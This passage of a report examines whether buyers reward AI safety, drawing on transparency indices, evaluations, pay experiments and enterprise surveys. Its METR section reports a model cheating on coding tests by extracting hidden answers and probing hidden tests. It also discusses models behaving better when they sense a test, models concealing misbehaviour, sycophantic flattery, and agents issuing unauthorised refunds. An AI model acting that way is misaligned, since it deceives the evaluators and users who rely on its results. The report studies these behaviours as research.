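Complete unraveling would have put the number for risk tests close to 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the developer to lawsuits. If so, even a developer with good risk results might withhold them on legal advice, and a buyer could infer little from its silence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) that the index scored, all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

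The scores show some sign of buyers' influence. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged about 68 points, while the other nine averaged less than 30. Business customers may ask harder questions than consumers do. But all four also wrote their own reports, and companies that did so scored considerably higher. And one company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business-focused firm. The index would also miss anything large customers learn privately under contract.

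The index prompted some companies to publish how they protect their model weights, according to Wan and colleagues, so some disclosure had little to do with buyers.

### The documents a buyer receives

A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. A buyer may also see an evaluation by an outside organisation or a certificate from an auditor.

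| Document | What it measures | Who pays | Buyer's own use | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Capabilities, risks and safeguards, in tests the developer selects | The developer | Rarely covered | Need a new card |
| Benchmark score | Performance on fixed tasks | The benchmark's maker builds it; the developer often runs it | Covered only where the tasks are similar | Need a new score |
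| Outside evaluation | Whatever the evaluator has the access and time to test | Varies; the developer often supplies access | Rarely covered | Need a new evaluation |
| Certificate | Often the company's procedures | Usually the company seeking it | Depends on the scope of the audit | May stay valid |

Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that model cards, the shorter forerunners of system cards, vary widely in how informative and usable they are. A system card also describes the model before the agency adds its own instructions, booking records and connections to payment systems, any of which could introduce new failures.

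A high benchmark score may also partly reflect memory, because the model may have seen the questions during training. No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so buyers cannot correct for this. Most benchmarks also measure ability rather than safety, and being better at writing software does not in itself make a model less likely to leak a passport number.

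Certificates often concern the company more than the model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate can remain valid after a change of model because it doesn't cover how any particular model behaves. Anderson raised the issue of who pays for evaluations under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Under the older American "Orange Book" scheme, the party that would rely on the product evaluated it, whereas under Common Criteria the vendor pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate the vendor's own product.

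Independent rankings of AI companies' safety depend on what the companies supply. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes the 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Seven experts graded nine companies using public data and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Mistral, which had not answered the questionnaire, came last. It told reporters that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Buyers cannot easily tell how much of a low grade is due to poor safety rather than an unanswered questionnaire.

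Documents also go out of date quickly. The transparency index scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a capability index. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a change log for their models, but at least six do not disclose a protocol for versioning and retiring them. Those companies' customers may struggle to confirm that the model they tested is the one they are using.

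### Three answers from one evaluation

Specialists have far more skill and access than a travel agency, but they still have trouble evaluating models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

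When METR (2026) gave these tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR's result depended on how it scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
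|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluation therefore depended partly on the developer's own figures.

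OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed the text. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An earlier METR report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes the same notice. METR argues that the arrangement is worthwhile because developers can share more technical detail with a tester who will keep it private. The post lists the access OpenAI provided and doesn't mention payment.

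METR mainly tested what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and much less whether it was aligned. It noted that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but found this partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour, and so would probably catch worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Testing before release cannot distinguish that model from one that has really improved. According to METR, telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

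Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. They also found evidence that models act covertly less often when they think they are in a test. A good result may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves with customers.

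### What buyers can test for themselves

Most of the mistakes a chatbot might make at a travel agency are much easier to check for. The agency can put a thousand past enquiries to the chatbot and compare its answers with the correct ones. If it finds no errors, and the enquiries are typical, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. It can repeat the test on another developer's model and after every update, without needing a system card or having to trust the developer.

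This is a good but partial reply to the lemons argument. At 200,000 enquiries a year, an error rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 600 errors, which may be tolerable if they misstate refund terms but not if they leak passports. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million enquiries, the agency would need about three million trials without one. Trials on typical enquiries also reveal little about how the model would respond to an attacker, who will choose untypical ones. Individuals are less able than companies to judge a model. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments in which people struggled to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it, and explanations could make this harder.

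What buyers can test also affects which safety work developers do. In the lemons example, the safe model was worth $40,000 more to the agency and cost $35,000 more to supply. Suppose preventing ordinary errors accounts for $25,000 of that value and $22,000 of that cost, and preventing hidden flaws accounts for the remaining $15,000 and $13,000. If the agency can test only for ordinary errors, the developer will prevent those and leave the hidden flaws, although both kinds of work are worth more to the agency than they cost.

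Failures can be sorted by who is able to test for them.

| Who can test | Examples of failures | How they test |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Wrong refund terms, insults, legal advice the chatbot should not give | Past enquiries with known answers, repeated after each update |
| Specialists | Safeguards that give way to a skilled attacker, help with cyberattacks or pathogens, poor protection of the weights | Attempted attacks, expert-designed tasks, inspection of the developer's security |
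| Nobody yet, reliably | Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test, misbehaviour that a model has learned to hide, disasters too rare to show up in trials | No accepted method |

Buyers can use specialists' results if somebody publishes them. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public ranking of how well models' safeguards withstand attacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported a hundredfold difference between leading models. An agency would be unlikely to discover such a difference from its booking enquiries. The ranking lets developers with stronger safeguards charge for them, if buyers care about the attacks it covers.

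Failures can move between rows of the table. Better methods could let specialists detect some hidden misbehaviour, but models can also become too capable for the tests specialists already have. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which was precise enough to support a judgement that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three estimates from the same kind of measurement and didn't trust any of them.

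## Experiments on what users choose and pay for

Even a perfect measure of safety would earn a developer nothing if buyers ignored it. Experiments can test whether buyers ignore such a measure, because the researcher knows which AI systems are good and controls what participants see. The participants are mostly individuals from online panels rather than companies, and the harms studied are wrong answers, leaked data and bad advice, not disasters.

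### A market of good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues built a small lemons market for *When Life Gives You AI*. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin mark looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and each correct answer earned them 10 pence. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would get about 55 per cent right.

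Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and nobody told participants which. A new set of ten appeared after every decision, so participants could not find one good system and stay with it. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others got partial disclosure, an accuracy score for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose poor training data made them fail on new cases. A small group got full disclosure, which also showed the quality of the training data and so identified the good systems with certainty.

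Erlei and colleagues compared participants with an imaginary person who cares only about expected earnings and so delegates whenever the chosen system is more likely to be right than that person is. The chances below follow from the experiment's design.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a correct answer, no information | Choosing a system with a high score | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
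| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Someone who gets 55 per cent right on their own should always delegate when three systems are bad. When six are bad, delegating makes money if they can see the scores and loses money otherwise. When nine are bad, they should delegate only with full disclosure.

Real participants were much less decisive. Across the groups with no information and partial disclosure combined, they delegated about 60 per cent of decisions when three systems were bad, 48 per cent when six were, and 33 per cent when nine were. The scores made no significant difference to these rates. Participants without information learned little over 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

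Partial disclosure helped anyway, because it changed which system people picked. A low score always meant a bad system, and people could avoid low-scoring systems without any calculation. With three bad systems, the scores led to about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions, and with six, about 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was small and not statistically significant, because three of the four high-scoring systems were bad.

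Only 30 people got full disclosure, all of them in the market with nine bad systems. They could see which system was right 90 per cent of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions to AI. They each got about five fewer answers right than if they had delegated everything, which implies that they were right on only about half of the decisions they made themselves.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI, but the experiment did not test these explanations. Across all groups, people who knew a task better delegated less, which could reflect overconfidence or real skill. Participants' stated willingness to take risks did not predict delegation. The payment may also have been too small to matter, because five correct answers were worth only 50 pence.

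A score that steers existing users towards the better product may be enough for a developer competing with rivals. But prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, so the experiment cannot show whether users would pay more for quality or whether developers would respond. The experiment also defined quality as accuracy. Erlei and colleagues caution that safety is harder to measure and explain, and that users might underestimate risks even with full disclosure.

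### Getting prices from hypothetical choices

A discrete-choice experiment estimates how much people would pay for a feature by asking them to choose between products that differ in several ways at once. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each participant chose six times between two invented subscription plans and could refuse both. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

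It costs nothing to tell a survey that privacy is worth $50 a month. A choice between plans at least makes people give up one thing to get another. Because Zou varied the price and the features independently, the analysis can separate their effects. It assumes that a plan's value to a user is

V = β_review × Review + β_train × Train + β_ads × Ads + β_price × Price

Each of the first three variables is 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficients (β) measure how strongly each feature, or each extra dollar, affects the choice. The chance that a user picks plan 1 over plan 2 is then

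exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂))

The probability of choosing plan 1 is 50 per cent if the plans are equally attractive, and rises as plan 1 improves. The researcher finds the coefficients that best fit people's choices. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the feature's value in dollars.

Zou found that a promise of no human review raised the chance that people chose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar a month lowered it by about one point. The promise was therefore worth about as much to them as a discount of $11.20 a month.

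| Promise | Value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | Much the same | Much the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The two privacy values rise with the sensitivity of the task, but the value of avoiding advertising does not. This pattern makes sense, which suggests that participants were paying attention.

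The dollar amounts are probably less reliable than the ranking of the three promises. The estimates put their combined value at $20.63 a month, yet only 18 per cent of participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about two-thirds of ChatGPT's users had no paid plan. Ignorance could explain some of the gap, since roughly 60 per cent of participants did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Participants were also spending imaginary money. Zou calls the figures relative valuations, not market prices, and the estimates leave out every choice in which a participant refused both plans.

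### Bidding for a guarantee

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) measured willingness to pay with real money. Their 610 participants shopped on a simulated website and earned coins worth 2 cents each. They received 20 coins for a standard basket of products and 35 for a basket personalised by AI. Personalisation required the shopper's data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, and others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 per cent. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a random surcharge instead of a leak.

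The threat of a leak put participants off using the AI only when they could not tell how likely it was. When they knew that the chance of a leak or a surcharge was 30 per cent, about half used the AI in either case. At that chance, the AI added 15 coins and cost 9 on average, so it was worth using for anyone who cared only about money. When the chance was vague, 56 per cent used the AI if they faced a surcharge, 42 per cent if a leak would reveal their preferences, and 34 per cent if a leak would reveal their age, gender and income.

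Participants then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round of shopping. The bidding used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, in which a computer draws a random price, here between 0 and 30 coins. Anyone who bid at least that much buys the label, and pays the random price rather than their own bid. A shopper therefore does best to bid exactly what the label is worth to her. If it is worth 12 coins and she bids 8, she misses out when the price is 10. If she bids 16, she overpays when the price is 14.

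A bid above 15 coins makes no financial sense, because a shopper can always avoid a leak by taking the standard basket, which is worth only 15 coins less. Shoppers who had used the AI at a known 30 per cent risk bid 17.3 coins, but would have bid about 9 if they cared only about money. Across the whole experiment, AI users bid 17.7 coins on average and non-users 13.6, although the theory predicted that users would bid less because they had already shown they would accept the risk.

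The perfect guarantee may have inflated these bids. A more realistic label that cut the chance of a leak from 30 to 10 per cent would prevent two-thirds of the expected loss. But someone buying peace of mind might pay far less than two-thirds as much for it, because they would still have to worry about a leak. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* also points out that the losses in the experiment were immediate and easy to calculate. After a real leak, the damage may come years later and take many forms.

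There are two further reasons to doubt that the bids measure demand for privacy. Participants who faced only a surcharge bid about as much as those who faced a leak, so most people were probably paying to avoid any uncertain loss. And because bids could range from 0 to 30, random bids would also have averaged 15. Better evidence of a privacy motive is that participants who learned their data had leaked later raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins, while those who drew the surcharge hardly changed theirs.

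The label also seems to have encouraged people to use the AI. In the second round, 80 per cent of those who had bought the label chose personalisation, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Some of this difference would have existed without the label, because AI users had bid more for it and so were more likely to get it.

This is the closest of these experiments to a test of a safety certificate, but the participants knew that the label was always right, which buyers cannot assume about real labels. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* cites evidence that the privacy labels in Apple's app store do not always match what the apps do. Evidence from other products is more encouraging. Erlei and colleagues cite certification experiments in which buyers paid sizeable premiums for quality that a credible third party had verified, and studies in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve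 and moved customers towards the better ones. However, diners can notice some of what a hygiene inspector checks for, and a hidden flaw in a model would be harder for buyers to notice.

### When users prefer the worse answer

A label helps only if people want what it certifies. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily, shows that people sometimes don't want what a label certifies.

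Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. Participants who got sycophantic replies felt more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, their belief that they were right was about 25 per cent higher and their willingness to repair the relationship about 10 per cent lower.

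Participants also liked the sycophantic AI more. In a preprint with the same title, which covers two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

However, each participant saw only one of the two versions, so none chose between them. Participants received a flat fee, so their preference cost them nothing. In the live conversations, the researchers had instructed the non-flattering version to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of being condemned rather than enjoyment of flattery.

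In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

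Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory.

Making a model more flattering does not always make users like it more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave four versions of one model to 200 people discussing public policy and 198 people writing emails. One version was objective, one was the model's default, and two flattered users mildly or strongly. In a separate test that repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the default 59.6 per cent and the most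 flattering 8.7 per cent. Users found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the flattering versions significantly above the default.

Those users never saw the results of the factual test, and the objective version did not lead to better emails, so they had little reason to reward its accuracy. The clearest evidence that people prefer advice that serves them worse comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts. The other experiments mainly show that people dislike disagreement.

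Either preference gives a developer that trains a model on users' ratings a reason to make the model agree more. Existing models may already have shifted this way. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Demand can therefore work against this part of alignment, at least until the flattery becomes obvious enough to annoy people, as it did after one update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

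### Imaginary and real money

Naveed and Fain cite a survey in which people asked what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more than any other value. A company that relied on that survey might have built something like the objective version, which its users would have rated lower. What people say they want can therefore be a poor predictor of what they enjoy, even when the product is free.

Payment is a stricter test, though the dollar figures in the privacy studies are not directly comparable. Zou's $11.20 is a hypothetical monthly charge covering all of a person's conversations. The 17.7 coins that AI users bid for the leak label are worth about 35 cents and cover one round of a game. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* cites field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay a modest premium for a more private option, which suggests that both figures may be too high. Using real money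 doesn't fully correct for this, because an experiment also directs people's attention to a single risk and gives them an explanation of it that someone signing up for an assistant on a phone doesn't get.

The value people put on privacy also depends on whether they already have it. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* describes earlier research in which people demanded a lot of money to reveal sensitive facts but would pay only a little to protect the same facts. Users of AI assistants might likewise want a large discount to give up privacy they have by default, but may not pay even a small fee for it if the default is to share their conversations. An experiment that measures only what people would pay for privacy could therefore understate how much they would mind losing privacy they already had.

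### Paying to protect other people

Zou's participants and the bidders were protecting something of their own, their conversations and their coins respectively. Only the sycophancy experiments involved harm to someone else, such as a friend or relative who never receives an apology. Users gave higher ratings to the AI that made an apology less likely, but nobody had told them about this effect, so their ratings don't prove that they were indifferent to the other person.

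None of these experiments asked people to pay to protect a stranger or to make a disaster less likely, so they do not measure how much users value such protection. They do show how protecting the user might conflict with protecting others. A developer that has staff read suspicious conversations to catch fraudsters cannot also promise that no human will ever review a conversation, the promise Zou's participants valued most.

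The bidding experiment could measure buyers' concern for other people if the 30-coin loss fell on another participant, chosen at random, instead of the buyer. If the average bid for the label then dropped from 16 coins to 4, that would suggest buyers give a stranger's loss about a quarter of the weight they give their own.

It would be harder to measure what users would pay to reduce severe risks. Researchers can't expose participants to a catastrophe, so they would have to go back to hypothetical plans, perhaps listing a yearly chance of disaster among the features. People find very small chances hard to compare, and nobody could vouch for the numbers in these plans. Free riding would also distort the answers, because one subscriber who switches to a safer developer hardly changes the risk to the world. Someone who would refuse to pay an extra $5 a month alone might still vote for a rule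 that charged every subscriber that amount. Researchers would need to ask about both choices, but only the first question would measure buyer demand.

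## Surveys of companies that buy AI

Companies have more at stake than people playing for small sums, and many employ staff to vet suppliers. Surveys of these companies cover what they want from AI, what they check before using it, and how easily they could switch suppliers. Most of the surveys' sponsors own part of an AI developer or sell services to the companies surveyed, so they have a reason to prefer certain answers.

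### Security, capability and price

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveys large companies every year. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports answers from 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. An outside firm chose them from its own database and included only companies already using AI, so the sample is not random. Even in a random sample of this size, a figure near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

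Capability seems to explain which developers gained customers. Executives who had adopted Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis consistently pointed to how fast the models had improved. Data security was one reason more than a third of the companies preferred closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, to open models, which a company can download and run itself. Sixty-five per cent of the companies preferred established software suppliers where they had the option, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. "Trust" could mean that the supplier will keep data confidential, stay in business or respond when customers need help.

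The previous year's edition, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, came closer to ranking the reasons companies choose a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability, which they took as a sign that companies had come to trust the models' performance. Companies still tended to want a leading model for highly visible work, but often chose on cost alone for simple internal tasks.

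They also found that companies now use checklists to buy models, much as they do for other software. In February 2026 Jeetu Patel, president of Cisco, which sells security products, called security "a prerequisite for adoption", according to TechTarget's *AI security worries stall enterprise production deployments*. If security is an item on a checklist, a developer benefits from meeting the requirement but gains little by exceeding it.

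One survey did put security and safety first, narrowly, among companies' reasons for moving to a new model. A 2024 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs Anthropic, found that companies cited security and safety 46 per cent of the time, price 44 per cent, performance 42 per cent and expanded capabilities 41 per cent (quoted in Willison, 2024, a software developer's blog). These shares add up to 173 per cent, so companies could give several reasons, and the gaps are too small to establish an order. The survey also combined security and safety in one answer, which could cover anything from encrypted records to a model that refuses to help fraudsters.

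By contrast, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, based on a survey of 150 technical decision-makers in June and July 2025, found that performance drove their choices and that they kept paying for the newest models even as older ones became much cheaper. Menlo invests in a developer of expensive models, so this conclusion suits its interests, but a16z, which backs a rival developer, also found that capability won customers.

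### What companies check before deployment

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents said their organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. The Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services. The 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included academics and members of civil society as well as executives, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*.

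The British government's figures are much lower. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covered a random sample of businesses between August and December 2025. DSIT has no product to sell. About a third of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24 per cent of that group had security practices to manage the risks, and a third of the group had no plans for any, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. The businesses with such practices were therefore about 8 per cent of all businesses.

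| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Executives, officials and others in 92 countries | Some security assessment of AI tools before deployment | 64% |
| World Economic Forum | The same | Periodic reviews instead of a single one | 40% |
| DSIT | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Security practices for AI's risks | 24% |
| DSIT | UK businesses | Reviews of the risks from immediate suppliers | About 10% |

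Most of the gap between 64 and 24 per cent probably comes from who answered. The Forum surveyed people who lead on cybersecurity, while most British businesses are small and have no such person. Some of the British respondents had not yet bought any AI to assess. The figure for supplier reviews, from the trade body techUK's *Government publish the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026*, covers suppliers of every kind. A travel agency choosing a chatbot is probably more like the British respondents.

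A company could also answer yes to the Forum's question with a weak process, such as having somebody read the developer's security certificate and file it. Asking how often a tool had failed the assessment, and what happened next, would be more informative.

Financial firms have more practice than most at checking suppliers, yet nearly half of those using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it in a 2024 survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, as Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports. This was partly because outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Firms have an incentive to look careful in front of their regulators, so this admission is more believable than a claim of competence would have been. In responses to the regulators, the industry has since called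 for closer scrutiny of third-party models and data, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

Large companies often start with public rankings when choosing an AI model. The executives in a16z's 2025 survey drew up shortlists using sites such as LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, then ran their own tests and asked employees for their opinions. These steps are unlikely to uncover a hidden flaw in a model.

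### What companies do to protect themselves

Black Duck, which sells software security products, studies what companies do as well as what they think. For the sixteenth edition of its Building Security In Maturity Model (Black Duck, 2026), security professionals interviewed staff at 111 organisations and recorded which of 128 security activities each organisation carried out. This is better evidence than an opinion poll, although the interviewers still relied on what staff told them.

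Black Duck reports a 12 per cent rise in organisations that rank risks to decide where they can safely use AI-written code. It also reports 10 per cent rises in tracking new AI vulnerabilities and in writing custom rules to catch flaws typical of AI-written code. The announcement gives no starting levels. A 10 per cent rise could mean an increase from 20 organisations to 22 or, if it means percentage points, an increase of 11 organisations.

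Black Duck attributes larger increases to government regulation, citing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and American government requirements. Nearly 30 per cent more organisations produced a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and automated checks of infrastructure security rose by more than 50 per cent. Black Duck did not test whether regulation caused these increases, but the comparison gives little reason to think that worry about AI is the strongest influence on these companies' security work.

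Little of this work puts pressure on AI developers. A bank that adds a rule to catch insecure code from a model becomes safer without changing the model. Such checks could even weaken demand for a safer model, because the bank has already dealt with part of the problem. They would strengthen that demand if the bank counted the flaws and used the count to choose its next model.

### The risks that buyers name

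In most surveys, companies cite wrong answers and security as risks more often than any others. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, and McKinsey sells advice on all three. In the survey, 74 per cent of respondents considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72 per cent considered cybersecurity one. For almost every risk, fewer organisations were working to reduce it than considered it relevant. The gap was especially wide for personal privacy and intellectual property infringement.

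In the World Economic Forum's survey, data leaks were the leading concern about generative AI, named by 34 per cent of respondents, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. The share naming attackers' growing capabilities fell from 47 to 29 per cent. In the TechTarget report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also named control over what data a model can reach as a top concern, and said he thought nobody had a great answer to it yet. Such failures would hurt the buyer or its customers, and the buyer would probably hear about them.

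Harm to people outside the transaction is a much lower priority. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's general survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), asked which AI risks organisations were working to mitigate. It ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 participants. Inaccuracy was the most common answer, while physical safety, national security and political stability were among the least common.

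Surveys usually offer a fixed list of answers, so a concern may be missing from the results only because nobody asked about it. McKinsey's list is more informative because it included national security and political stability. But McKinsey asked what organisations do, and a travel agency, for example, can do very little about national security. Its managers might leave that box empty even if they worry about the subject as citizens.

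The leading concerns in these surveys do not include theft of a developer's model weights or models that behave well only when tested. The closest item on McKinsey's list is "unauthorized or unintended action", such as an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) issuing refunds without permission. The companies that earned the most from AI were much more likely than others to be working on this risk. They were also 2.7 times as likely to be using agents other than coding agents at scale, so concern about this part of alignment may grow as more companies let AI act for them.

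### Whether a buyer could leave

A buyer that finds a model unsafe can pressure the developer only by threatening to leave, unless its contract provides another remedy. Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, reports a survey of 542 American executives and decision-makers that Zapier commissioned and ran between 30 January and 6 February 2026. All of them worked for organisations that were paying for AI. Zapier sells software that makes it easier to switch between AI models, so it benefits if companies worry about depending on an AI vendor.

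Eighty-nine per cent of the executives said changing suppliers would take a month or less, and 13 per cent said it would take a single day. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms. Of those, 42 per cent reported a smooth transition, and 58 per cent said the move had failed or taken significantly more effort than they expected.

Together, these figures mean that about 38 per cent of all the executives had been through a difficult or failed move. Only 11 per cent thought a move would take more than a month, so at least a quarter must have had trouble and still expected to finish a move within a month. They may be right, because a move can take twice the planned effort and still finish in three weeks. The 58 per cent does not show how many companies were stuck, since it combines moves that failed with moves that were harder than planned.

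Switching models is difficult because of what a company builds around them. Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that companies used to design their applications so that models were easy to replace. Agents made this harder because they work in several steps, and changing the model at one step can disrupt later ones. One executive told them that his company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, with pages of instructions for each agent, and that checking the agents' quality was not easy.

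Suppose the travel agency's developer lets its safeguards weaken, and the extra leaks and complaints cost the agency $20,000 a year. A rival offers a safer model at the same price, but moving would cost $50,000 in rewritten instructions, new tests and repairs to the booking system. If the agency expects to use the chatbot for two more years, staying would cost it $40,000, which is less than the cost of moving, so it stays. The developer could impose losses of almost $25,000 a year before moving would save the agency money. If the agency also thinks the move has a one-in-four chance of failing and leaving it with the old model, that figure rises to about $33,000.

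The agency had far more power before it signed, when it could have chosen the rival at no extra cost. Developers still have to compete for new customers, which protects existing customers if everybody gets the same model. But new customers can reward only the safety they can see, and a buyer often learns about the rest from using the model, after leaving has become expensive.

In a16z's 2026 survey, 81 per cent of companies were using or testing at least three families of models. The 2025 edition found that companies used several models mainly because different models suit different tasks, so this may not make it much easier to leave a developer. A company that writes software with one model and answers customers with another has no backup for either job. McKinsey found that 32 per cent of organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI coding tools.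 This made them less dependent on ordinary software suppliers and probably more dependent on AI developers.

Few companies change supplier. In Menlo's 2025 survey, 11 per cent had done so in the past year, 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 per cent had changed nothing. Menlo says switching is relatively easy but increasingly rare. Low switching could mean that customers are satisfied or that they find it hard to leave. Zapier's figure is much higher, at two-thirds, but it includes attempted moves, has no one-year limit and covers all kinds of AI platforms.

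### Whether stated priorities change purchases

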